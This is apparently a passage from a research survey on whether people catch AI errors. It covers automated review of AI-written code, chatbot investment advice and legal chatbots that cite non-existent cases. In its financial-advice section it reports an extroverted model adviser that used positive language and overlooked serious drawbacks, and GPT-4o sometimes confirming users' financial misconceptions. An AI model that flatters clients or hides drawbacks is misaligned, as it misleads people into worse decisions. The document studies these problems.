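Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They would probably have risen if reviewers had started letting through much more faulty code. He and colleagues also found that authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging another kind of change. But they were also more likely, by about the same amount, to add a new feature, which suggests that they were busier rather than that the AI-written changes were worse.

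These results fit at least three explanations. Review, including the automated kind, may still have caught enough errors. The code may have improved so much that it needed less review. Or more defects may have got through without anyone finding them yet. In the hypothetical figures below, all three produce the same number of visible failures:

| Per 100 pull requests | Review still adequate | Better code, weaker review | Defects not yet found |
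| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defects submitted | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Share caught in review | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Defects merged | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Share discovered so far | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Visible failures | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden defects | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A company that tracked only visible failures could not tell that the last column had three times as many hidden defects as the others.

The last explanation is hard to dismiss because AI-written pull requests increased most steeply after November 2025 and the records end in April 2026, so much of this code had been in use for less than six months. Silent defects can take longer than that to cause trouble, and programmers in experiments miss many of them even when checking only one short function.

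Rapid growth in pull requests can also make reverts look rarer than they are. If 10 of every 1,000 pull requests are reverted three months later, and volume has grown by 30% in the meantime, those reverts will be 10 of 1,300 pull requests, or about 0.8% instead of 1%. He and colleagues counted the pull requests that undid earlier work, which doesn't show whether AI-written changes were reverted more often than others.

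Developers may also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The added fixes might have repaired old problems or new ones, and the data don't show which. Some of the growth may come from labelling, because the researchers classified pull requests largely by their titles and AI tools write more standardised titles than people do. Still, the growth in bug fixes makes the flat rate of follow-up fixes less reassuring.

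He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that interpretation seems right. To learn more, the company could randomly assign some pull requests to full human review and others to automated review, then count the defects found in each group over the next year. It could also ask experienced engineers to examine a random sample of changes that nobody had reviewed.

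### What automated reviewers detect

Automated review is now good enough to make the first explanation plausible. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark from bugs that people had found in real projects. For each bug, they took the project back to the pull request that contained it and asked an AI agent to review that pull request, without saying that anything was wrong. Three language models judged whether any of the agent's comments identified the bug.

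The public part of the benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories. In its five highest-ranked comments, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7%. A review by the best agent cost an average of $2.97 and took about ten minutes.

Half of the bugs were ones that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and half were ones that people discovered later. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the former and 64.2% of the latter. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1%, but this follows from how they built the benchmark. The human reviewers get credit for every bug in the half they originally caught, and the agent adds 64.2% of the other half:

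combined detection = (100% + 64.2%) / 2 = 82.1%

Nobody tested people working with the agent. The figure also depends on reviewers who have an automated review looking as carefully as the original reviewers did, and the silent approvals give some reason to doubt that they would. The benchmark cannot include bugs that nobody has found.

The agents' detection rate fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from two very large private repositories. In the open-source tasks, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the private ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. A company's own results could therefore be well below 71.9%.

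The agents usually had more trouble recognising a bug than finding where to look. Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both gave its intended behaviour. If an agent writes both the code and the description, an automated reviewer may accept the same mistake in both.

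The benchmark doesn't count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the ones that didn't match the known bug could have been useful, trivial or wrong. A developer has to find out which, so a $3 automated review can still take a lot of their time.

A model that can detect bugs won't necessarily help a person find more of them. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention and increased the number of minor issues they found, but not the number of serious ones. The reviews also didn't save time or make the developers more confident. A newer model would probably point out more of the serious bugs, but the experiment shows why a company should measure what its reviewers find as well as what the model finds.

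### How reviewers experience the change

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Many questions went to only part of the sample. Of those asked whether their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed. The shift is attractive partly because automated tools can deal with small errors, leaving people to ask whether a change is a good idea.

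Reviewers often had to work out what a change was for because the author had not read the code or could not explain it. One interviewee said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Among respondents, 60% said large pull requests had become more common, and 13% said they had become less common. Almost half (47%) said it had become more common for them to review code less thoroughly than they wanted to.

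Among respondents, 47% said that descriptions lacking necessary context had become rarer, while 20% said they had become more common. But 62% said their exchanges with authors felt less like opportunities for mentoring. A company might not notice this loss until years later, when it needed experienced reviewers to replace the current ones.

In the survey, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But people who used it reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews than people who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers had more reason to adopt it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews.

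Reviewers' workload can grow even as each review gets faster. If AI cuts the time per review by 20% but the number of reviews doubles, reviewers spend 60% more time on them. AI review may still have prevented an even larger backlog, but the survey can't show what would have happened without it.

Respondents also said which other strategies they had used or seen, and chose up to two as the most helpful. The table shows the five strategies chosen most often, plus training, which few respondents had used or seen but which those few often chose. The last column is the second divided by the first, so its values are approximate.

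| Strategy | Used or seen | Picked as most helpful | Share of those who knew it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Authors finish the change before requesting a review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
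| Reviewers get training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |

The last column may overstate support for rare strategies, since someone who knew only two could pick both. These are also opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not measure whether any strategy reduced defects or saved time. In most of the popular strategies, the author or the organisation does more work before the reviewer starts.

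### Who does the extra work

An author can now produce a large change in minutes, and if she doesn't test or explain it, the reviewer has to. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this missing preparation "reviewability debt". They surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, many recruited through open-source projects, and 78% reported that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

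The survey asked how willing respondents would be to accept various changes without further explanation, assuming that the automated tests had passed:

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvements | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

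The percentages are for respondents who said they were likely or very likely to accept the change. The gap is widest for reorganised code, where the author claims that the program's behaviour hasn't changed. Passing the tests doesn't prove that, so the reviewers' caution makes sense. However, respondents always answered about human-written changes first, and the question about AI-written changes specifically mentioned additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

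Few respondents rejected AI-written code on principle. Before starting a detailed review, 66.5% wanted the tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for postponing a review, selected by 64.9%, was a vague, generic AI-written description. These conditions return some of the work to the author, who has to understand the change well enough to explain it.

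An open-source maintainer can impose such conditions on a stranger more easily than an employee can on a colleague who has a target to meet. One developer in the study by Newman and colleagues mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week. The company with the doubling target also used merged pull requests as its official measure, which leaves out time spent reviewing other people's work. Some practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wanted rules to protect that time, including limits on how many AI-written pull requests a contributor can have open at once.

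## Whether clients can tell good financial advice from bad

When a client asks a chatbot how to invest her savings, she is often the only person who reviews its answer. A programmer who reviews a colleague's code knows how to program, but the client may be asking because she doesn't know enough to choose investments herself.

### An experiment with role-played investors

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people through a university and analysed the results of 60. The adviser was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each participant played one of three investors: a healthcare enthusiast looking for growth, a cautious investor who wanted regular income, or a risk-taker who looked for undervalued companies. For each investor, a text of 150 to 200 words implied three preferences without listing them.

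The experiment had two stages:

1. The model interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences, typically for about five minutes, and the software summarised the answers in a client profile. Researchers call this preference elicitation.
2. The participant discussed four companies with the model, one at a time, then ranked them as investments.

A financial expert had scored each company from 0 to 3, with one point for each of the investor's preferences it met. The experiment therefore had a correct ranking, which is rare in financial advice, and stock market luck couldn't affect it.

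Each participant tried two versions of the adviser. In one study, 29 people compared a version that had the client profile with one that didn't. In the other, 31 people compared a version with an extroverted personality to one with a conscientious personality, and both versions had the profile.

### How well participants ranked the companies

The researchers compared each participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, the formula is:

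rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of companies and *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks. With four companies, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/10. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, some possible results are:

| Participant's order | Σd² | rho |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 1.0 |
| B, A, C, D | 2 | 0.8 |
| A, C, D, B | 6 | 0.4 |
| B, D, A, C | 10 | 0.0 |
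| D, C, B, A | 20 | −1.0 |

People who ranked the companies at random would average 0. The participants' averages were:

| Adviser | All participants | Interview succeeded | Interview failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the profile | 0.11 | | |
| With the profile | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| With the profile, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| With the profile, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

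An interview counted as successful if the model captured more than half of the investor's preferences. The average after successful interviews was 0.48, only a little better than the result of putting the second-best company last, shown in the third row of the earlier table. The rise to 0.48 was statistically significant, but the overall rise from 0.11 to 0.31 was not.

### When the interview goes wrong

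The model captured 70% of the preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert who did the same interviews with a few participants. It did about as well as the expert for the healthcare enthusiast and slightly worse for the cautious investor. It captured only 53% for the risk-taker, while the expert captured 89% and guessing would have captured 50%.

Participants caused some of these errors by confusing financial terms, such as growth stocks (companies expected to expand quickly) and value stocks (companies that look cheap). The model also invented preferences, especially when participants gave unsure or contradictory answers. One contradiction was asking for companies that sell non-essential goods while wanting to avoid companies that depend on the economy. Sales of non-essential goods usually fall in a recession, so a good adviser would ask which preference mattered more.

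Takayanagi and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as a sign that a misinformed adviser steers people towards the wrong companies. That is plausible, but the averages imply that only about a quarter of the interviews failed, so the correlation of −0.23 is based on roughly seven people. The interviews also didn't fail at random. A participant who thought her investor wanted growth stocks when he wanted value stocks would have given the model wrong answers, and she might have ranked the companies badly even without advice.

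### Why satisfaction was a poor guide

Participants rated the adviser almost the same whether or not it had their investor's profile. Their average rating for how well it understood their needs was 5.76 out of 7 without the profile and 5.72 with it, and their average trust in its competence was 5.69 for both versions. The only significant difference was that they thought the version with the profile provided more of the financial knowledge they needed. A sample of 29 could easily miss a small difference in trust, but there is no sign of a large one in these averages.

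In the study of personalities, participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again than the conscientious one (5.46 against 4.89), although they ranked the companies less well with it (0.12 against 0.26). The extroverted adviser used more positive words and tended to overlook serious drawbacks. Takayanagi and colleagues don't report a significance test for the difference in rankings, so the extroverted adviser may not have been worse. Even if the two were equally good, better decisions would not explain why participants preferred the extroverted one.

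Real clients might do better than these participants, because someone who lives on her dividends is unlikely to forget that she wants them. They might also do worse, since few people have preferences as clear as those in a written profile. The small model was far from the best available even when the experiment took place in late 2024. A current model would probably interview people better, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one.

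### How far people follow the advice

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied whether people act on AI investment advice. The participants were 400 employed adults in South Korea whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. They divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their choices. Their bonus depended on how their portfolio performed.

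GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o received the same information about the products but recommended quite different portfolios. GPT-4 Turbo's was riskier and more concentrated. Each participant saw only one of the two portfolios, chosen at random, and didn't know which model had produced it.

About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's final choices. For example, if one recommendation put 60% of the money in risky products and another put in 20%, the people who saw them might choose averages of 45% and 30%, a difference of 15 percentage points instead of 40.

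Most participants (81%) changed their portfolio. Of these, 95% moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half the suggested amount. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

Moving halfway to the AI's recommendation didn't depend on good judgement about which portfolio was better. People whose first portfolio offered less return for its risk than the recommendation changed more, but they didn't end up significantly closer to the recommendation. Those who wrongly believed their first portfolio was better made changes just as large, but moved less towards the AI's. However, the researchers asked about this belief after people had decided, so some may have been justifying their choice.

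The two recommendations led to different levels of risk but no detectable difference in the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's return per unit of risk. A client could therefore retire with more or less money depending on which model her pension provider used, and the screen would not show her that another model had recommended something else.

### Style and source labels

How advice sounds also affects how good people think it is. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 US adults advice about personal-finance decisions, written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. The facts, figures, core reasoning and direction of the recommendation stayed the same across the three styles. Some participants saw a correct source label, some saw a wrong one, and some saw none.

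People rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Without labels, the gap in how well the advice seemed to fit the situation was 0.60 standard deviations. Adding correct labels changed little, but advice in the AI's style scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for both fit and overall quality when it was falsely labelled as a planner's than when it had no label.

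Participants may be partly right to prefer the planner's style. They found it easier to read, and a client is less likely to misapply advice she understands. But she would be wrong to think the same text fits her situation better because its label has changed.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, appear to analyse the same experiment in more detail. The style, the label and the type of decision explained at most 15% of the variation in how people rated quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice. Adding participants' other ratings, such as how safe or well-reasoned the advice seemed, raised this to 69% for quality, 76% for trust and 83% for willingness to follow it. The increase may partly reflect a general impression, since someone who likes an answer tends to rate it highly on every question.

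Neither paper shows whether people can recognise bad advice, because the researchers didn't vary whether the recommendation was sound. They also wrote the planner's versions, so a real planner might sound different. Participants averaged 2.66 out of 3 on a short financial quiz, which suggests that style can influence even people with basic financial knowledge.

### When conversation corrects or reinforces a mistake

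A model can also help a client by correcting her mistaken beliefs. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, ran three preregistered studies on common misconceptions, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts future returns. Participants rated their agreement with ten such statements from −100 to 100, without knowing that the statements were misconceptions. The researchers then focused on the one each person believed most strongly.

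In the first study, GPT-4o countered the misconception with explanations that finance professors had supplied. Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with neutral statements that people also discussed with a chatbot. The effect was still there among the participants who returned ten days later.

The second study compared this with other activities:

| Activity | Effect on the misconception, compared with an unrelated task | Share who became more convinced |
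| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated task | | 10.8% |
| Writing down reasons for the belief | No significant change | About 20% |
| Engaging with a model not told to correct it | No significant change | 27.6% |
| Talking to a model told to correct it | Fell by about 49 points | About 8% |

"More convinced" means that a person's agreement rose by at least 5 points. One possible reason for the 27.6% is that GPT-4o was inconsistent. When the researchers asked it about each statement five times, it sometimes agreed with a misconception and sometimes disagreed. If a client asks the model to check her plan to buy last year's best-performing fund, it could therefore encourage her to go ahead.

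The comparison isn't entirely even because the two versions differed in length as well as purpose. Only the corrective one involved a conversation of several turns. The researchers excluded people who sent the corrective chatbot fewer than three relevant messages. They kept 76% of that group but at least 95% of the others, which could make the correction look stronger if people who resisted it tended to stop early. This can't explain why people became more convinced after engaging with the model that had no instruction to correct them.

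In the third study, arguments too simple for a participant's self-reported financial sophistication were much less effective, and people found them less convincing. Arguments that were too complex worked about as well as ones at the right level. In the first study, less sophisticated participants found the chatbot more credible and changed their minds more. That helped them when the chatbot was right, but the same people might be easier to mislead. Ross and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that argued for a misconception, and they measured beliefs, not what people did with their money.

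### Advice that depends mainly on one answer

Some faults don't show in any single piece of advice. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 1,000 imaginary clients and asked them to choose a portfolio for each client from 20 investment products. The profiles included age, income, savings, debts, investment timeline and stated tolerance for risk. The researchers then trained a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the profiles, which showed how much each detail affected the recommendations.

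They measured how far the advice depended on a few details by squaring each detail's share of the predictive weight and adding the results:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

The score is the sum of the squared weights of the client details, so ten equally important details would give 0.1 and a single decisive one would give 1. GPT-4o's recommendations on shares scored 0.780, mainly because stated risk tolerance carried 88.2% of the weight. The researchers call this dependence on one or two details "heuristic collapse". It was weaker in GPT-5.4, where risk tolerance carried 55.3% of the weight for shares. Making the models search the web reduced the dependence in some asset classes but made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client.

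Suppose a 30-year-old with large savings and a 62-year-old with heavy debts both describe themselves as aggressive investors. The model might recommend mostly shares to both. The older client can see that her portfolio matches how she described herself, and the explanation may mention her age. But to find out whether her age made any difference, she would have to ask several times with her real age and several times with it changed to 30, since a model's answers can vary by chance.

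Relying on one detail can be reasonable. Whether a client was saving for education largely determined the models' use of tax-advantaged accounts, which makes sense because one of the products was a college savings plan. Risk tolerance should also matter a great deal for shares, but it measures how much risk a client is willing to take, while income, debts and timeline determine how much the client can afford to take. Ross and Lo tested no human advisers. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study by Rumpf and colleagues did include them, and found language models far more sensitive to risk preferences than people were.

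### What clients put in their questions

In the experiment with role-played investors, the model asked the questions, but in practice many clients just type a request, and what they leave out can affect the answer. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, along with a description of their finances. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount.

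The researchers then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 to 89. Each year, a simulated person asked for advice in a real respondent's words, with details such as age and income changed to match the simulated person's. A second model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest.

Following the advice would have brought most people closer to what standard economic theory recommends than their own behaviour did. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and nearly all invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds. The model's replies also covered important subjects that people had forgotten. Only 6% of respondents mentioned having money available at short notice, but it came up in 84% of the replies. A client who can't judge advice may therefore still gain from following it.

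The advice had weaknesses that a client would probably not notice. After a job loss, for example, the model recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough savings to avoid them. When the researchers replaced respondents' words with a structured request that gave full details and referred to lifelong financial planning, the model's advice kept spending steadier over time and relied less on simple rules.

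Outcomes also depended on how people asked. Simulated wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher with requests written by men, by people with more financial knowledge, or by people who had used AI for financial guidance before. About two-thirds of the gender gap in recommended investment in diversified share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The remaining third came from the model, which recommended more shares when the researchers added a statement that the writer was a man to an otherwise identical request. A woman could not detect this difference by reading only her own advice.

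These results apply to people who follow the advice completely, whereas the participants in the Korean experiment followed it only about halfway. The simulated clients also couldn't ask or answer follow-up questions, and a real conversation might supply some of the missing details.

### What a professional adviser adds

The closest field evidence on professional review comes from a large German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built a machine-learning model (not a language model) that gave advice on investing in personal loans. Bankers saw its advice and decided what the bank would recommend. The bankers' changes affected the type of advice but did not reduce its average quality, contrary to the fear that human overrides do more harm than good.

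The researchers then gave money to customers visiting a branch, who made initial investment decisions and received advice at random from one of three sources:

- the AI alone;
- a banker working with the AI;
- a banker working with the AI, presented as advice from a banker.

Customers followed advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments, and were financially better off as a result. Mentioning the AI made no significant difference to how closely they followed the banker's advice. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable relying on the advice. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that customers thought combining the banker and the AI had produced better advice.

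The banker therefore helped mainly by persuading customers to take advice that was already good. The same reassurance could do harm if the advice were bad. If a firm asks an adviser to sign a model's plans without checking them, clients might be more willing to follow the plans even though they are no better.

No published experiment or field study seems to have counted the errors that professional advisers catch when they review a language model's financial advice. The interviews by Takayanagi and colleagues suggest that an adviser might help most in working out what the client wants. The human expert did this much better than the model for the risk-taking investor, though only three participants with that profile spoke to the expert. An adviser who sees only the finished plan may miss a mistake about the client's preferences, because the plan can still look consistent. To catch the mistake,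 she would have to ask the client some of the questions again.

An adviser who reviews a model's advice would also need to be good at her job. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that human advisers are often expensive and can give poor advice or have conflicts of interest. An adviser who earns commission on a fund might override the model's sound recommendation of a cheaper one, and the client would be no better able to judge the adviser's decision than the model's.

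## Whether clients and lawyers check legal answers

A client who asks a chatbot a legal question can check more of the answer than one who asks for an investment plan, because legal answers usually cite statutes or court decisions she can look up. Researchers have tested whether people would act on such answers but haven't recorded whether anyone looks up the law first.

### Answers from lawyers and from GPT-4o

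In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 people recruited online. They wrote 18 short legal problems inspired by questions posted on Reddit, six each on traffic, planning and property law. GPT-4o and three UK lawyers, one for each area, answered the problems.

In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from lawyers and nine from the model. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each answer.

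| Experiment | People | Source of the advice | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 50 | Hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First | 50 | Shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second | 78 | Hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

In both experiments, people were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice when they didn't know the source. When they did know it, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Labelling the source may therefore reduce the preference for the model, but the evidence is weak. The researchers calculated that their results are only about 1.6 times as likely if labels matter as if they don't.

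In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely it was that a lawyer or a model had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, the average participant had a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's answer as more likely to be by a lawyer. Guessing would give 50%, so people could tell the sources apart, but not reliably.

The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (an average of 124 words against 170) but harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complicated language for good advice. But in the experiment on styles of financial advice, people preferred the style they found easier to read. The lawyers were unpaid, and lawyers rarely answer a client in one paragraph, so the comparison may not reflect their best work.

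### What willingness to act leaves out

Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether any of the advice was correct, so the ratings can't show whether participants preferred the better advice.

Two of the published examples suggest how much checking could matter. In one, someone's father got a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law" after getting stuck on a speed bump. GPT-4o accepted this name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and based the advice on that.

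In the other example, a council refused permission for a metal fence. GPT-4o advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height requirements, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, a client who followed GPT-4o's advice might give up a fence she was entitled to build.

A user may start from a mistaken idea of the law, which the model then builds on. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes this as probably the most likely outcome when people without lawyers use a model, as well as the most worrying. Checking the answer's sources may not reveal the mistake, because it was in the question.

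Participants in the first experiment took a median of about 15 minutes to read and rate 20 items, or about 45 seconds each, which left little time to look anything up. They also had no real dispute of their own at stake. Someone facing eviction might check more carefully, but might also be more rushed.

Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed a representative sample of 488 people in Germany about two uses of AI: a chatbot that answers legal questions and helps to draft documents, and a tool that reads both sides' documents and proposes a settlement. Respondents named a broad variety of risks and benefits and weighed them against each other in complex ways. The public evidently understands that legal AI involves trade-offs, but people can know that chatbots make mistakes and still not check the answers they get.

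The EU AI Act treats the settlement tool as high-risk but not the chatbot, so its human oversight rules would not apply when a client asks a chatbot for advice.

### What people without lawyers can look up

People who represent themselves in court have to check the model's citations or leave that to their opponent and the judge. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), American litigants without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers courts across the country, and one tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

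The closest American equivalent is probably CourtListener, a free service from the non-profit Free Law Project. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a tool that finds a case from its citation. CourtListener doesn't contain every decision, so a failed search doesn't prove that a case is fake, but it is a reason to look elsewhere.

### Finding a case and reading it

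Looking up a case is quick, but only reading it shows whether it supports the argument. Hicks matches four kinds of mistake with what can catch them:

| Mistake | What can catch it |
| --- | --- |
| The cited case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| A later court has overturned the decision | A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a case |
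| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A brief can contain these mistakes even if every citation in it is genuine.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave an example of a misleading citation. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, an AI research tool might reply that the state's courts are split and cite a real case that it wrongly describes as accepting the defence under certain conditions. Checking only that the case exists would make the answer seem more reliable than it is.

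*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a stricter standard that requires a legal authority to support the claim in the relevant place, at the relevant date and in the relevant type of court. A tool that never invents a case could still often fail this standard.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

Some companies claimed that their legal research tools avoided hallucinations by retrieving documents before answering. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its sources didn't support it.

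The range of 17% to 33% given earlier comes from this study. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI were at the lower end, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was at the upper end. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives a rate of 43% for GPT-4, which had no special legal tools.

If each answer had an independent 17% chance of being wrong, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. At a 33% error rate, the chance would be 98%. But the researchers designed their questions to probe the tools' weaknesses, so everyday questions might produce fewer errors.

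These results are also old. A journal published the study in April 2025, but the researchers first released it on 30 May 2024, so they can't have tested any later version of the tools. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason.

The problem persists in recent court cases. According to Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026) admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that even tools from trusted legal companies can make errors. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, the person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Neither case shows how often today's tools are wrong.

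Newer tests of ordinary chatbots suggest progress has been uneven. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of those from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or paired a case name with the wrong reference. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

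If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one of these errors at the lowest error rate, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document than early models did, and the cases are less famous, so a lawyer has more to check and is less likely to recognise a fake. These per-citation rates are not comparable with those of Magesh and colleagues, who counted wrong answers and included misdescribed cases.

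### A trial with law students

A tool's error rate doesn't show how many errors remain in the finished work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that retrieves documents), with o1-preview (an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering) or without AI.

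Vincent AI and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of about 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. Work done with o1-preview contained some invented material, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI.

The result for Vincent AI is encouraging, but it doesn't show how good the students were at checking. The tool may have invented very little, or the students may have removed what it invented, and the trial measured only the combined result. To find out, researchers would need to compare the tool's answers with what each student submitted. A practising lawyer might also check more carefully than a student, because she could lose a client or her licence, or less carefully if she has a filing due that evening.

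### Where the check broke down

In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the opposing lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers who had filed the brief stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

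The lawyers had tried to support the model's earlier output with further output from it. A search of a court database would probably have exposed the problem. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had "doubled down" after being warned.

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided in June 2025, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim. The council's lawyers said they couldn't find the cases, but the solicitors who had instructed the barrister dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. The barrister denied using AI and said she had copied a case from her own list, but the High Court rejected that explanation.

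At the same hearing, the court considered *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself with the help of AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. A solicitor in the other case had also relied on someone else's research without checking it. The court referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators.

Courts can also fail to check a language model's work. In 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi issued a temporary order against a state law on the teaching of diversity. The order cited an appeal decision that didn't exist, quoted invented passages of the legislation and mentioned declarations by fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The court explained that a law clerk had used generative AI and that the draft should never have gone on the public record.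 In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later injunction and assigned the case to another judge.

If that explanation is right, the court published the draft before anyone had checked it properly. Training the clerk to recognise invented cases might have helped, but so would a system that prevented anyone from publishing an order until a second person had recorded the checks.

Lawyers may also use AI unintentionally. A Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) describes a senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The reference reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A firm that requires checks only when someone opens a chatbot would miss this kind of use.

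### Why the number of cases isn't a failure rate

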